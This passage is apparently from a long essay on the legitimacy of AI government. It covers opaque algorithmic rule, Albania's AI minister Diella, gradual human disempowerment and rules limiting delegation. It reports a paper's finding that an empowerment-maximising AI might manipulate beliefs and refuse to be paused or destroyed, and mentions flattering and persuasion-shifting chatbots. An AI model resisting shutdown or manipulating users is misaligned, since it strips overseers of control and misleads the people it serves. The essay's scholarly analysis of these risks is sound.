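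Some people would trust an AI more than that. Gregory Kaebnick's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* (The Hastings Center, 2026) begins with Silicon Valley reactions to Pope Leo's encyclical. A founder of AGI House, a group home for software developers, told a reporter that AI would achieve what many religions claim their gods could, and that it displaces God.

Kaebnick answers with a puzzle from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Are good things good because God chooses them, or does God choose them because they are good? Many believers reply that this is a false choice because God and goodness are inseparable. Kaebnick points out that this reply doesn't work for AI, since nothing becomes good because an AI chose it, and anyone can imagine an AI choosing something terrible. So people should pursue the good whether or not AI is godlike, and they should regulate AI because blind acceptance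 is dangerous.

Kaebnick is right that an AI's choices don't make things good. He also asks why anyone would assume that AI would choose good at all, but the premise here is that AI judgment outperforms humans', which includes choosing good. His argument therefore leaves room for relying on an AI with a proven record, just as people sensibly rely on a thermometer even though it doesn't make the room warm. But they would still have to remember that the AI and the good are separate, because anyone who defines good as whatever the AI chooses could never notice the AI choosing badly.

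This matters greatly for Clara's country because its vote is useless if people define good government as whatever the AI does. *ASI as the New God* (2024) gives an idea of how that could happen. It suggests that utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total benefit, could be used to rationalize a superintelligence's decisions. It also claims that no believer thinks the disasters God sends contradict his benevolence. The claim about believers is too strong, since Ivan, in the chapter before his poem, refuses any future harmony that depends on the suffering of children. But some believers do trust God through disasters because they think he is good by nature. If Clara's neighbours trusted an AI in the same way, they would see even a famine as part of its plan.

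### People who are hungry

An outcome-based critic may object that freedom is easy to praise when you have enough to eat. The Inquisitor predicts that people will one day march under the slogan "Feed men, and then ask of them virtue!", and the critic thinks their demand will be reasonable.

A poor country might have 500,000 births a year and lose 60 of every thousand children before age five. If an AI government cut that to 10, it would save 25,000 children a year. *Not About AI* praises people who embrace freedom and choose "the suffering path". That choice may be admirable when the suffering is their own, but in this case other people's children would suffer.

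One answer is that the hungry need not choose between freedom and bread. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press, which counts against the Inquisitor's claim that free people will never have enough bread for all. Governments that face voters and newspapers have a strong reason to get food to people in time. This is good evidence against rule by human dictators, but weaker evidence against rule by the AI, which by assumption would feed people without any threat from voters.

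The writer Dmitry Merezhkovsky, whom Brown cites, suggests a better answer. He pointed out in 1901 that the real Christ fed five thousand people, so the Inquisitor was wrong to claim that people must choose between bread and the freedom Christ offers. An AI could likewise tell the health ministry where to send food and medicine, and leave the ministry free to refuse. Suppose ministers sometimes refuse for bad reasons, so that child deaths fall only to 20 per thousand. The country would still save 20,000 children a year, but another 5,000 would die because the ministry was free to refuse. Those deaths are far too many to dismiss, but they justify only giving the AI control of food and medicine, not letting it choose anyone's religion.

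The critic should also ask the hungry what they want, which the Inquisitor never does. In 1838, when many British workers were short of food, the preacher Joseph Rayner Stephens told a crowd demanding the vote that the vote was "a knife and fork question". They wanted political power partly because they expected it to feed them. The critic can reply that an AI would feed them better, but people who depend on someone else's goodwill have reason to worry even while they are eating. In the Inquisitor's own account of the first temptation, the people Christ could have fed would have followed him "for ever trembling" in case he took the bread away.

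If parents in the poor country understood all this and still chose the AI, a well-fed foreigner would have little right to stop them. The parents would be wise to set a date for its powers to end. For centuries the Roman republic appointed dictators for emergencies, normally for no more than six months, but Julius Caesar, whose sword the Inquisitor wishes Christ had taken, later became dictator for life.

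## Can opaque government by AI be legitimate if it governs better?

Suppose the parents in the poor country never got to choose. A foreign company takes over the health ministry's computers, and its AI saves the same 25,000 children a year. The decisions are as good as they would have been after a vote, but people could still ask what gave the company the right to make them.

Political philosophers call the right to govern *legitimacy*. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that researchers have written much more about whether automated decisions are fair than about why the people who control the systems are entitled to make those decisions. The distinction is old in Christianity. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reads Jesus's instruction to give back to Caesar what is Caesar's as assuming that Caesar is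 not a robber. Nobody would owe a robber taxes, even if he spent the money better than Caesar would.

Imagine a dry valley with a hundred farms, whose crops would be worth $50 million in a year of good rain. In a drought, the farmers' association shares out the river water, and the valley loses 20% of its crop. The government then has an AI set a quota for each farm, and fines anyone who takes more. Losses fall to 12%, which saves the average farm $40,000 a year. But nobody, including the engineers, can tell one farmer, Elena, why her quota is half her neighbour's.

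### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses *algocracy* to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in public decisions. He uses the term neutrally, and it doesn't imply that machines have seized power, so the valley is an algocracy even if an official signs every quota.

Danaher worries about opacity and sets aside the complaint that governments collect data in secret. Even if the ministry told Elena exactly what it had recorded about her farm, she still couldn't follow the reasoning that led from those records to her quota.

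How much that matters depends on what makes a government legitimate. Some theorists look only at results and others only at procedure. Danaher thinks both count. If only results mattered, a court could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it led to more accurate verdicts. If only procedure mattered, a respectful process that predictably ended in disaster would be beyond criticism. His argument is short:

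1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Better performance doesn't remove the threat and may cause it. People adopt algorithms because they work, then build more complicated ones on top of them. Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where software assigns each item to whichever shelf has room, so books may sit beside saucepans. This wastes less space, and the workers know its purpose, but they can't find anything without the software.

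The ministry might say Elena understands enough because she knows the AI saves crops. Danaher rejects a similar reply about software that picks out likely tax evaders. He thinks a state that respects its citizens as equals must let them examine and challenge the factors it uses against them, though it need not show them every line of code.

Engineers could try to build an AI that people can understand. Danaher sees three obstacles. Companies and governments keep their systems secret, even programmers often can't tell why a machine-learning program gave an output, and each program depends on so many others that nobody understands the whole system. A legislature could remove the first obstacle. Suppose that, because of the other two, an explainable AI is less accurate, and the valley loses 14% of its crop instead of 12%. The explanations would cost Elena about $10,000 a year. She might think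 they are worth the money, but in a hospital, a less accurate AI could lead to more deaths.

Danaher's first premise is too demanding as it stands. English juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and an election result is the sum of millions of unexplained votes, yet few people think either is illegitimate. Danaher could reply that ordinary citizens take part in both. That seems right, but it means that taking part can make up for not understanding. Farmers who chose the opaque AI and can dismiss it have a weaker complaint than farmers who had no say in adopting it. And since Danaher counts results as well as procedure, his argument can't show that opaque government is always illegitimate. It identifies a drawback, which a large enough improvement in results might outweigh.

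### Resistance and accommodation

Danaher considers two responses. One is resistance, which means blocking or dismantling the algorithms, as the writer Evgeny Morozov has urged. Danaher doubts that this would work, because the technology is everywhere and people hardly notice it. He also doubts that it would be right, because tax agencies short of staff could catch more evaders with algorithms, and public services need the money. He cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation can protect minorities from biased officials and suggests that majorities may dislike it for that reason. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this, since programmers can build in their own biases, but he concludes that algorithms might improve procedures as well as results.

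The other response is accommodation, which means keeping the algorithms and finding some way for people to keep up with them. Danaher discusses four proposals:

- **Human review.** A 1995 European directive gave people a right not to face certain serious decisions made solely by automated processing, and the regulation that replaced it contains a similar right. But a reviewer may not understand the system either. If she does, Elena has to trust her, and the valley has exchanged algocracy for *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know more.
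- **Better brains.** Drugs or implants might help ordinary citizens keep up with experts. Danaher thinks no modest improvement would let anyone follow a system that sorts billions of data points.
- **Watching the watchers.** Citizens could record officials with their own cameras and sensors. This would give Elena more data without helping her understand it.
- **A private AI.** Each citizen could have an AI to interpret the government's. Danaher compares this with the teams of people and computers that then played the best chess. The top teams weren't those whose human members understood chess best, and success seemed to require deferring to the computer.

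He thinks the best hope is to combine a legal right of review with some kind of enhancement, but he isn't optimistic that the enhancement will arrive in time.

The private AI looks more promising than it did in 2016, since Elena can now paste the ministry's letter into a chatbot. But the chatbot may give her an explanation she can follow that doesn't match how the system set her quota. If it says she got less water because her soil is heavy clay, she could test this by having the ministry run the system again with sandy soil and checking whether her quota changes as predicted.

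### Authority as a service

An outcome-based critic can make a stronger argument than pointing to the harvest. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. On his *service conception*, authorities exist to serve the people they direct. An authority over Elena is normally justified if she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating its directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

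Elena already has reasons to water her trees and to leave enough for the farms downstream. She can't work out how much to leave, because it depends on a hundred farms and next month's weather. If she keeps to the AI's quota, she does both things better than she would by guessing. So the AI seems to have authority over her water.

*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) uses Raz's theory to separate two kinds of authority. A theoretical authority, such as a weather service, gives people reasons to believe something, while a practical authority gives them reasons to act. *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* (Himma) explains that, for Raz, a practical authority's decision preempts the reasons it depends on. On this account, Elena shouldn't average the quota with her own estimate.

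Raz's conditions restrict the authority that his theory seems to give a superhuman AI. One condition is that directives should rest on reasons that apply to the people who receive them. Suppose an engineer secretly gives his cousins' farms extra water, and the valley loses another 1% of its crop as a result. The opaque AI now loses 13%, so its overall record is still better than that of the explainable AI, which loses 14%. Yet some of its quotas serve the engineer's family, and Elena has no reason to serve them.

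Raz's independence condition limits authority further by excluding matters in which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. An AI couldn't acquire authority over whom Clara marries or whether she prays, however good its choices were. This gives a religious objector much of what she wants in private life, but it doesn't protect Elena's view about the river, because her neighbours depend on the same water.

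Authority also depends on a condition about credentials. As Placani (2021) explains it, people must be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby finds it hard to tell whether Raz also requires them to hold such a belief. If he does, the AI has no authority over a farmer who has never looked at its record.

Either way, Raz asks for less than Danaher does. Elena can know that the AI works without knowing how it works, if someone independent of the ministry has checked ten years of harvests and how they were shared among the farms. But the AI may also have to decide whether the valley should give up its old orchards to save the fish in the river. Harvests would not show whether it had decided well, so a good record on crops would not qualify it to make that choice.

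### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that even perfect expertise would not give anyone a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he grants that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know more about which ones are. But he imagines answering such an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks those who exercise power over others need a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept.

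Elena's doctor may know exactly what she ought to eat, but still has no right to make her eat it. Raz can agree, since what she eats is the sort of thing she should decide for herself. The river is different because somebody has to divide up the water, and it is reasonable to ask why the job shouldn't go to whoever does it best.

Estlund replies that reasonable people disagree about who the better judges are. If educated citizens got extra votes, everyone else would have to accept that their neighbours were better judges, and the educated might share an undetected bias. An AI escapes part of this objection because it isn't anyone's neighbour, and the farmers can agree on what counts as a lost crop, though less easily on what counts as a wrong choice between orchards and fish. Catholics and utilitarians could reasonably reject each other's judgments of such choices, as they could when assessing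 an AI moral adviser. So Estlund's objection is strong when the AI chooses a government's aims, and much weaker when it pursues an aim that the people it governs already share.

Surveys show what people do accept rather than what they could reasonably accept, but they give some idea of where people would object. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 participants, who valued explanations from AI most when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to trade explanation against accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same conditions. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) put similar choices to two citizens' juries in Britain. The jurors preferred accuracy in medical cases. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanation at least as much as accuracy, partly because it helps people to improve their prospects and to spot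 bias.

People seem less willing to let AI govern alone than alongside politicians. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about ways of making European Union policy. Respondents tended to regard AI as illegitimate as the sole decision-maker. They rated politicians working with AI about as highly as politicians alone on process and results, though not on citizens' opportunity to take part.

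These answers to hypothetical cases can't settle who has a right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt warn that people often mistake public acceptance for legitimacy. The engineer would still be cheating the people of the valley if most of them accepted his quotas because they didn't know about his cousins.

### The Pope on power

Pope Leo's political argument in *Magnifica Humanitas* is mainly about who controls AI. In a passage quoted in Commbox's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, he warns that making AI behave more ethically isn't enough if only a few people decide what counts as ethical (107). He also wants to "disarm" AI, which includes rejecting the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern" (110), much as Estlund rejects the assumption that expertise does.

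Leo also relies on *subsidiarity*, the Catholic principle that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect. In Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, he says communities must not become "passive recipients of decisions made elsewhere" and should contribute to discernment and oversight.

Pope Pius XI gave the classic statement of the principle of subsidiarity in 1931, when he wrote that it is unjust for a larger body to take over what a smaller one can do for itself. The smaller body needs only to be able to do the job, even if a larger one would do it better. The farmers' association can share out the river's water, so the ministry may not take over that job merely because its AI would save another 8% of the crop. If the association's mistakes were driving families off their land, the ministry would have a reason to step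 in. But under the principle, larger bodies should help smaller ones before replacing them, and the obvious way to help is to lend the association the AI.

Suppose the ministry does so. The association votes on the quotas' aims, publishes the results for each farm, and can switch the system off. Any farmer can see the records about her land, correct them and get a new quota. A few people no longer determine the AI's morality, and nobody governs the valley just by owning the computers. Leo's objections about power would then barely apply to this AI, although his claim that moral judgment is not calculation would still stand. The farmers would have chosen the aims themselves, which would also answer much of Estlund's objection. But voting wouldn't protect a minority of farms if the majority chose aims that ruined them.

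Opacity is harder to fix. Even if the association published every number inside the system, Elena still wouldn't understand how it set her quota. She could still usefully contest the facts it relied on, because correcting the record of her soil would make the quota more accurate. An appeal panel that could raise any quota it found harsh would be riskier, since it might add more mistakes than it removed, as most of the bail judges did when they overruled an algorithm.

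But people can't contest a reason that nobody can state. Suppose Jewish farmers who rest on the Sabbath don't irrigate on Saturdays, and the AI gives their farms less water because farms that skip a day tend to yield less. If the association knew, it might decide that nobody should lose water for keeping the Sabbath, even if that meant a smaller harvest. Auditors could discover the pattern by changing only the Saturday records and checking whether the quotas change, but they would have to think to run that test. This is a reason to want explanations even from a very accurate AI, because it can pursue the agreed aim well by means the farmers would have forbidden.

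### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to giving an AI a seat in government. Its AI system Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister in charge of public procurement, the contracts that a state awards to private firms. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he said Diella would be immune to bribes and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

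Rama defended Diella on performance, in a field where people had done badly. But IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, though the government promised that people would be able to audit the decisions. So there is no record yet that could satisfy Raz's condition about credentials.

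The same report describes a criminal investigation of the state agency that built Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior agency officials of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The contract for Diella isn't among the suspect ones, and prosecutors hadn't indicted anyone at the time of the report. But an AI that can't take bribes offers little protection if the people who maintain it can. The agency answers directly to the prime minister, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*. Rama called Diella his daughter, "very loyal to her father". He was joking about nepotism, but the remark also describes the arrangement Leo warns against, in which a few people decide what the machine is built to serve.

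Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November, as 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reported. It held that the decrees addressed only the prime minister and set no general rules that it could review in the abstract, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the ruling did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional.

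The judges nonetheless described Diella as a platform without legal personality that helps process data about tenders and was never a member of the cabinet. They added that using a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the official to whom the law gives that power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that they also called for a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend a system when someone may have tampered with its data.

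This is a legal version of Leo's claim that technical power gives no right to govern, and it doesn't depend on how well Diella performs. But it settles only who formally holds the power. An official who signed whatever Diella recommended would still be legally responsible, but he would have delegated the decision in practice, and a losing bidder might learn no more about why she lost.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the merits, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also rejected the view that the title was only a matter of image. That objection is reasonable, because a bidder who believes a machine made the decision may not think to ask which official is accountable.

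## Can many sensible delegations end in a loss of human control?

Albania's prime minister gave one job to one AI system, and the judges could identify which kind of official is responsible for it. Suppose instead that over twenty years, a country's parole board, hospitals, tax office, banks and newspapers each hand their decisions to AI after finding that it makes fewer mistakes than their own staff. Nobody votes to put AI in charge of the country, but people may end up with little influence over how it is run.

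Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this *gradual disempowerment* in *Position*, a conference paper. Their argument, first made in January 2025, does not require an AI that seeks power or a sudden jump in what AI can do. They argue that societies serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and laws, but also because economies, states and cultures have needed people to take part in them. If machines can take part instead, the second reason weakens.

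### Why it matters to be needed

A bakery pays its bakers because it needs them. The bakers spend their wages on things they want, so other firms profit by making those things. If machines do the baking, the farming and the accounts, people have less to spend and firms have less reason to make what people want, though firms could still grow by selling to one another.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Charles I of England ruled for eleven years without a parliament, but in 1640 he had to call one because he needed money to fight the Scots. With machines as soldiers and income from taxing machines, he could have kept ruling without one. Samuel warned that a king would take people's children to drive his chariots and cook his meals. A king with machines for that work wouldn't need the children, but he would also have less reason to listen to their parents.

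Ideas have needed people to spread them, so ideas that harmed their followers often died out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have only a few. AI systems don't need to have children or stay healthy to write and recommend things, so a belief that is bad for people could spread among them and keep reaching human readers.

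People can normally use their influence over the economy, the state or culture to correct problems in the others. Workers whose wages fall can vote for a party that promises to help, and citizens whose government ignores them can strike. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose influence over all three together. As firms run by AI paid more of the taxes, ministers would have more reason to please those firms than to please voters, so they would make it easier to replace workers with AI. More people would then lose their wages. If they also got their news and much of their company from AI, they might come to see human decision-making as old-fashioned and not object when more decisions were handed to AI.

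### What a fair comparison leaves out

In a hypothetical model, each agency could be right about its own AI while the country goes wrong. Suppose 100 public agencies of equal size have together delegated a share *a* of their decisions. An agency avoids 3 errors for every 100 decisions it delegates.

But the AI systems share some faults that nobody has noticed, like the one that led the water system to give less water to farms that rested on Saturdays. These faults spread to every agency through shared records and add 4*a*² errors per 100 decisions. The added errors rise with the square of *a* because more delegation creates more faults and leaves fewer people able to notice each one. The net gain per 100 decisions is therefore 3*a* − 4*a*².

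| Share delegated | Errors avoided | Errors added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The gain peaks when the share of agencies that have delegated, *a*, is 0.375, where the slope, 3 − 8*a*, is zero. But no agency has a reason of its own to stop there. Suppose 75 of the 100 agencies have delegated, and the 76th runs a trial and correctly finds that the AI would make 3 fewer errors in 100 decisions. If it delegates, the shared faults rise from 2.25 to 2.31 errors per 100 decisions at every agency. That is about 6 extra errors across the country for each 100 decisions an agency makes, but only 0.06 of them fall on the agency that caused them, and it can't detect the rest in its trial. If the other 24 agencies reason the same way, the country will make one more error per 100 decisions than before it had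 AI.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a risk beyond errors, which is that institutions might lose the ability to take back the decisions they delegate. In this scenario, institutions come to see human deliberation as a wasteful delay and delegate more. People then lose the capacity to judge, so they can't contest what the systems do. The systems end up with the power, even though people keep their votes and formal authority.

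### A reason that critics of religion can share

The argument about gradual disempowerment can persuade an outcome-based critic who rejects the duty-based and formation-based objections, because it is based on errors and victims, as her own reasoning is. It also applies to decisions such as water quotas, which hardly anyone thinks God reserved for people. Helen, the board member who feared losing her judgment, can use it to give the prisoner a better answer. If her judgment helps catch faults that affect the whole country, she isn't keeping it only for her own sake.

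But this argument gives a believer no reason for people to keep particular decisions, because in the model it makes no difference which ones they keep. A critic would have people keep the decisions where AI's advantage is smallest, while Benanti would have them keep those about life and liberty, even if AI's advantage there were large. Unlike a duty, the argument would also fail if delegation turned out to have no hidden drawbacks, leaving a believer with only the reasons she had before.

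Religious writers have begun to mention disempowerment, but they don't explain how it would happen. Jones (2025) writes in *God, Humanity and AI*, an article on a Seventh-day Adventist website, that "the inevitable ceding of control will result in the disempowerment of humanity". He cites an essay on gradual disempowerment for the claim that people will keep ceding control, but doesn't say why they can't stop, or why a government that uses AI would no longer serve them. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain both.

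Jones's own reporting also counts against the word "inevitable". He describes how Christian conservatives and a group that included the National Association of Evangelicals opposed a ten-year moratorium on US state AI laws, which the Senate then removed from a bill. In the same article, he quotes a letter in which evangelical leaders asked President Trump for AI tools that cure diseases, not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". That request concerns a different danger, since gradual disempowerment could happen even if every machine obeyed the agency that owned it.

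### Would good advisers prevent it?

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, that if AI is wise, people could ask it whether they are losing control. He thinks that if engineers can make AI truthful and loyal, presidents and company heads will have advisers who warn them in time, and will have good reason to listen. He also expects people to still own the machines, so the income will go to people even when nobody earns a wage. He adds that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control to a well-meaning AI could be a grave mistake.

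Davidson makes a good case that some people would stay in power. But he thinks the more likely danger is that a few owners and officials end up with nearly all of that power. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with bad aims, is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI that engineers have successfully aligned. It may not matter much to a baker who has lost her wages and influence that a human still runs the country.

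He also says the advisers might fail because people come to prefer AI that plays down the danger, and treat anyone who uses a more truthful system as a nuisance. That is easy to believe, since people rate flattering chatbots above honest ones. Even a truthful adviser would have trouble dissuading the 76th agency. It could explain that delegating would cause six errors to avoid three, but the agency would still improve its own record by delegating, unless a common rule stopped it.

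Engineers might build AI to protect human power directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and proposes an AI that tries to increase people's power and distribute it fairly. According to the paper, such a system might manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let them pause or destroy it. That refusal would take away one of the powers people would most want to keep.

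People may also resist without any help from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes things worse, as if societies would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The defeat of the moratorium supports him. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, similarly relies on politics for a remedy, on the grounds that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues have the partial reply that resistance works better when someone needs the people who resist. In 1955, when Alabama kept most of its Black citizens from voting, Black residents of Montgomery, organized largely through their churches, stopped riding the city's segregated buses. The bus company lost most of its passengers. A Supreme Court ruling was needed to end the segregation, but the boycott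 gave people without votes a way to apply pressure.

### People whom institutions already fail

The argument assumes that human institutions already serve people fairly well. A forum essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, disputes this. It cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 American policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the citizens generally lost. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further and treats war, colonialism and inequality as persistent features of human behavior.

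Being needed doesn't guarantee decent treatment either. In Exodus 5, Pharaoh won't let the Israelites go because he needs them to make bricks. A critic who judges by outcomes can conclude that people in the Israelites' position have little to lose from rule by AI and might gain a great deal.

The critic is right that Kulveit and colleagues can't defend every human institution, and they don't claim that existing ones are just. But people whom institutions already neglect may have few ways to make themselves heard except by withholding their work or money, and they would lose those ways too. The forum essay reaches the opposite conclusion from the critic's, arguing that people will come to depend on AI faster where institutions are weak, because those institutions are already bad at correcting their mistakes.

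### How large is the hidden cost?

The model's result depends on the number 4, which is made up. If the shared faults added only *a*² errors, full delegation would be the best policy, with a net gain of 2 errors avoided per 100 decisions. More generally, if they add *c* × *a*² errors, full delegation is best when *c* is 1.5 or less, and worse than no delegation only when *c* is above 3.

Nobody has measured anything like *c*. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in rounds. One anonymous participant, explaining a rating for loss of human agency, guessed that the chance of catastrophe was 10%, or 5% with practical precautions, partly because cheap precautions seldom address gradual disempowerment.

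*c* could be small. A few accident investigators find faults in aircraft that carry millions of people, so a country may not need most of its officials to keep deciding cases. AI might also outperform people at finding faults in other AI. If it did, the errors in the model could nearly disappear, but the worry about whom institutions serve would remain. A tax office could use AI to find every fault in how it collects taxes without serving the people who pay them any better.

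### Knowing when control is lost, and getting it back

Some delegation is harmless, so a warning about lost control has to explain what would count as losing it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define meaningful agency as people's practical ability, through their institutions, to shape important aims, challenge decisions and change the arrangements for AI. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost this influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A city that depends on AI to run its waterworks hasn't lost control if its engineers could take over next week. If the engineers have all retired and nobody can replace them or the AI, the city council may still meet, but it can no longer do much about the water supply.

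*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers an index of one person's disempowerment, which is what she could have attained without an adviser minus what she can expect to attain with one, both judged by the goals she started with. If she would have scored 60 alone and scores 50 with the adviser, her disempowerment is 10. But a benevolent adviser's help lowers the index, so a woman who can now do very little for herself may still have a low one. The model also leaves out advisers that change what people want, as Peter's chatbot did when it talked him out of wanting peace with his brother. Sharma and colleagues, who studied such individual users, consider the loss described by Kulveit and colleagues more permanent and pervasive.

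Delegation may suddenly become harder to reverse. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that people who rely on AI will keep most of their unaided ability up to some threshold, then lose it quickly and become reluctant to work without help. Researchers could test this by following matched groups with and without AI for a long time and occasionally making both work unaided. A steady decline would refute the prediction. Nobody has run this test yet, but if the prediction is right, a country that tested its officials' unaided ability early would find little decline and might delegate far too much.

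Agencies could run a similar check on themselves by having staff decide every case unaided one week in seven, like a Sabbath. In the model, an agency that had delegated everything would make 3 more errors per 100 decisions that week, or about 0.43 more averaged over all seven weeks. If every agency did this, the practice would be worthwhile as long as it cut the 4 undetected errors by more than 0.43.

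## Should the limit on delegation be fixed or move with performance?

An agency that works without AI one week in seven can still delegate too much in the other six. In the model of the 100 agencies, no agency had a reason of its own to stop delegating at the best point, so the country needed a common rule. The rule could be a bright line, which stays fixed however good the AI becomes, or performance-contingent, which lets the AI take over once it passes a stated standard.

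Suppose a legislature has two drafts of a rule for the parole board. The strict draft requires members to decide every case themselves. The flexible draft lets an AI decide once it has made fewer than 35 errors per thousand decisions for two years in a row.

### What each draft costs

The flexible draft requires somebody to count the errors. The company that sells the system wants it to pass, and so does a minister who has promised to cut the board's budget. The strict draft doesn't require anyone to measure the AI, but somebody still has to check that members are deciding cases and not just signing forms.

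If people make 50 errors in a year's thousand decisions and the AI would make 30, the strict draft leads to 20 avoidable errors a year for as long as it lasts. The flexible draft could increase errors if the AI's performance is measured wrongly. Auditors can see which released men reoffend, but they can't see which of the men still in prison would have been harmless. They might therefore count 30 errors when the true figure is 90, and the board would end up making 40 more errors a year than it did without AI.

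Let *G* be the number of errors that delegation avoids if the measurement is right, *L* the number it adds if the measurement is wrong, and *q* the chance that the measurement is wrong. Delegation reduces expected errors only if (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or *q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). For the board, that limit is 20/60, or one third. An audit that is right three times in four is wrong only one time in four, so the flexible draft is better by this measure.

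The result is different for a system that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. If a wrong measurement would do a million times as much harm as a right one would prevent, delegation is justified only if the audit is wrong no more than about once in a million times. Nobody has audited a million systems of any kind, so nobody could know that an audit was that reliable. An outcome-based critic can therefore accept a bright-line rule for nuclear weapons without believing in any duty to decide in person. Benanti has a different reason for such a rule, which would still apply if *q* were zero.

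The flexible draft would make delegation easier to reverse, since the AI loses the job when its score drops, but only if auditors keep measuring and the members can still judge cases. After ten years of delegation, the members may no longer be able to. The strict draft leaves the legislature free to delegate next year if the AI turns out to be as good as the company claims. A legislature that wanted some of both could require two votes, a year apart, to delegate a kind of decision, and only one vote to take it back.

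### Two rivals

Neither draft has to work under competition, because parole boards, unlike armies, don't fight each other. Suppose two hostile countries are each considering whether to let AI choose targets. AI reacts faster than officers, so if only one country delegates, it gains an advantage. If both delegate, neither has an advantage, and both risk a war that spreads before anyone can stop it. The table gives invented scores, with country A's first.

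| | B refrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Government A scores one point more by delegating, whatever government B does, and the same is true of B. So both delegate and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if neither had delegated. This can happen even if neither government is wicked or mistaken about how good its AI is.

Suppose that inspectors catch a country that delegates with probability *d*, and that other countries then impose a penalty *F*. A lone delegator can expect 4 − *dF*, compared with 3 if it refrains, so refraining is better only if *dF* exceeds 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors must catch more than half of all violations. With a penalty of 5, they must catch more than a fifth. Above the same threshold, A also does better by refraining when B cheats, because A could expect only 2 − *dF* from delegating, which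 is less than the 1 it gets by refraining.

Rivals who face the same choice every year might not need a penalty, provided each can find out when the other cheats. If A cheats and B responds by delegating too, A gains one point this year and loses one in every later year.

One argument for a bright-line rule is that violations are easier to detect. If the limit moves with performance, inspectors must show that a country's AI fell short of the standard, and the country will have its own test results to present. Under a bright-line rule, they only have to show that no person made the decision. Even that is difficult, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval can look just like one that doesn't, and engineers can change a drone's software after the inspectors leave.

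The scores are also based on the assumption that both countries do better if both refrain. That isn't true of every rivalry. If competition leads two clinics to have a more accurate AI read their mammograms, both clinics' patients benefit.

### Promises under pressure

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed this statement. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

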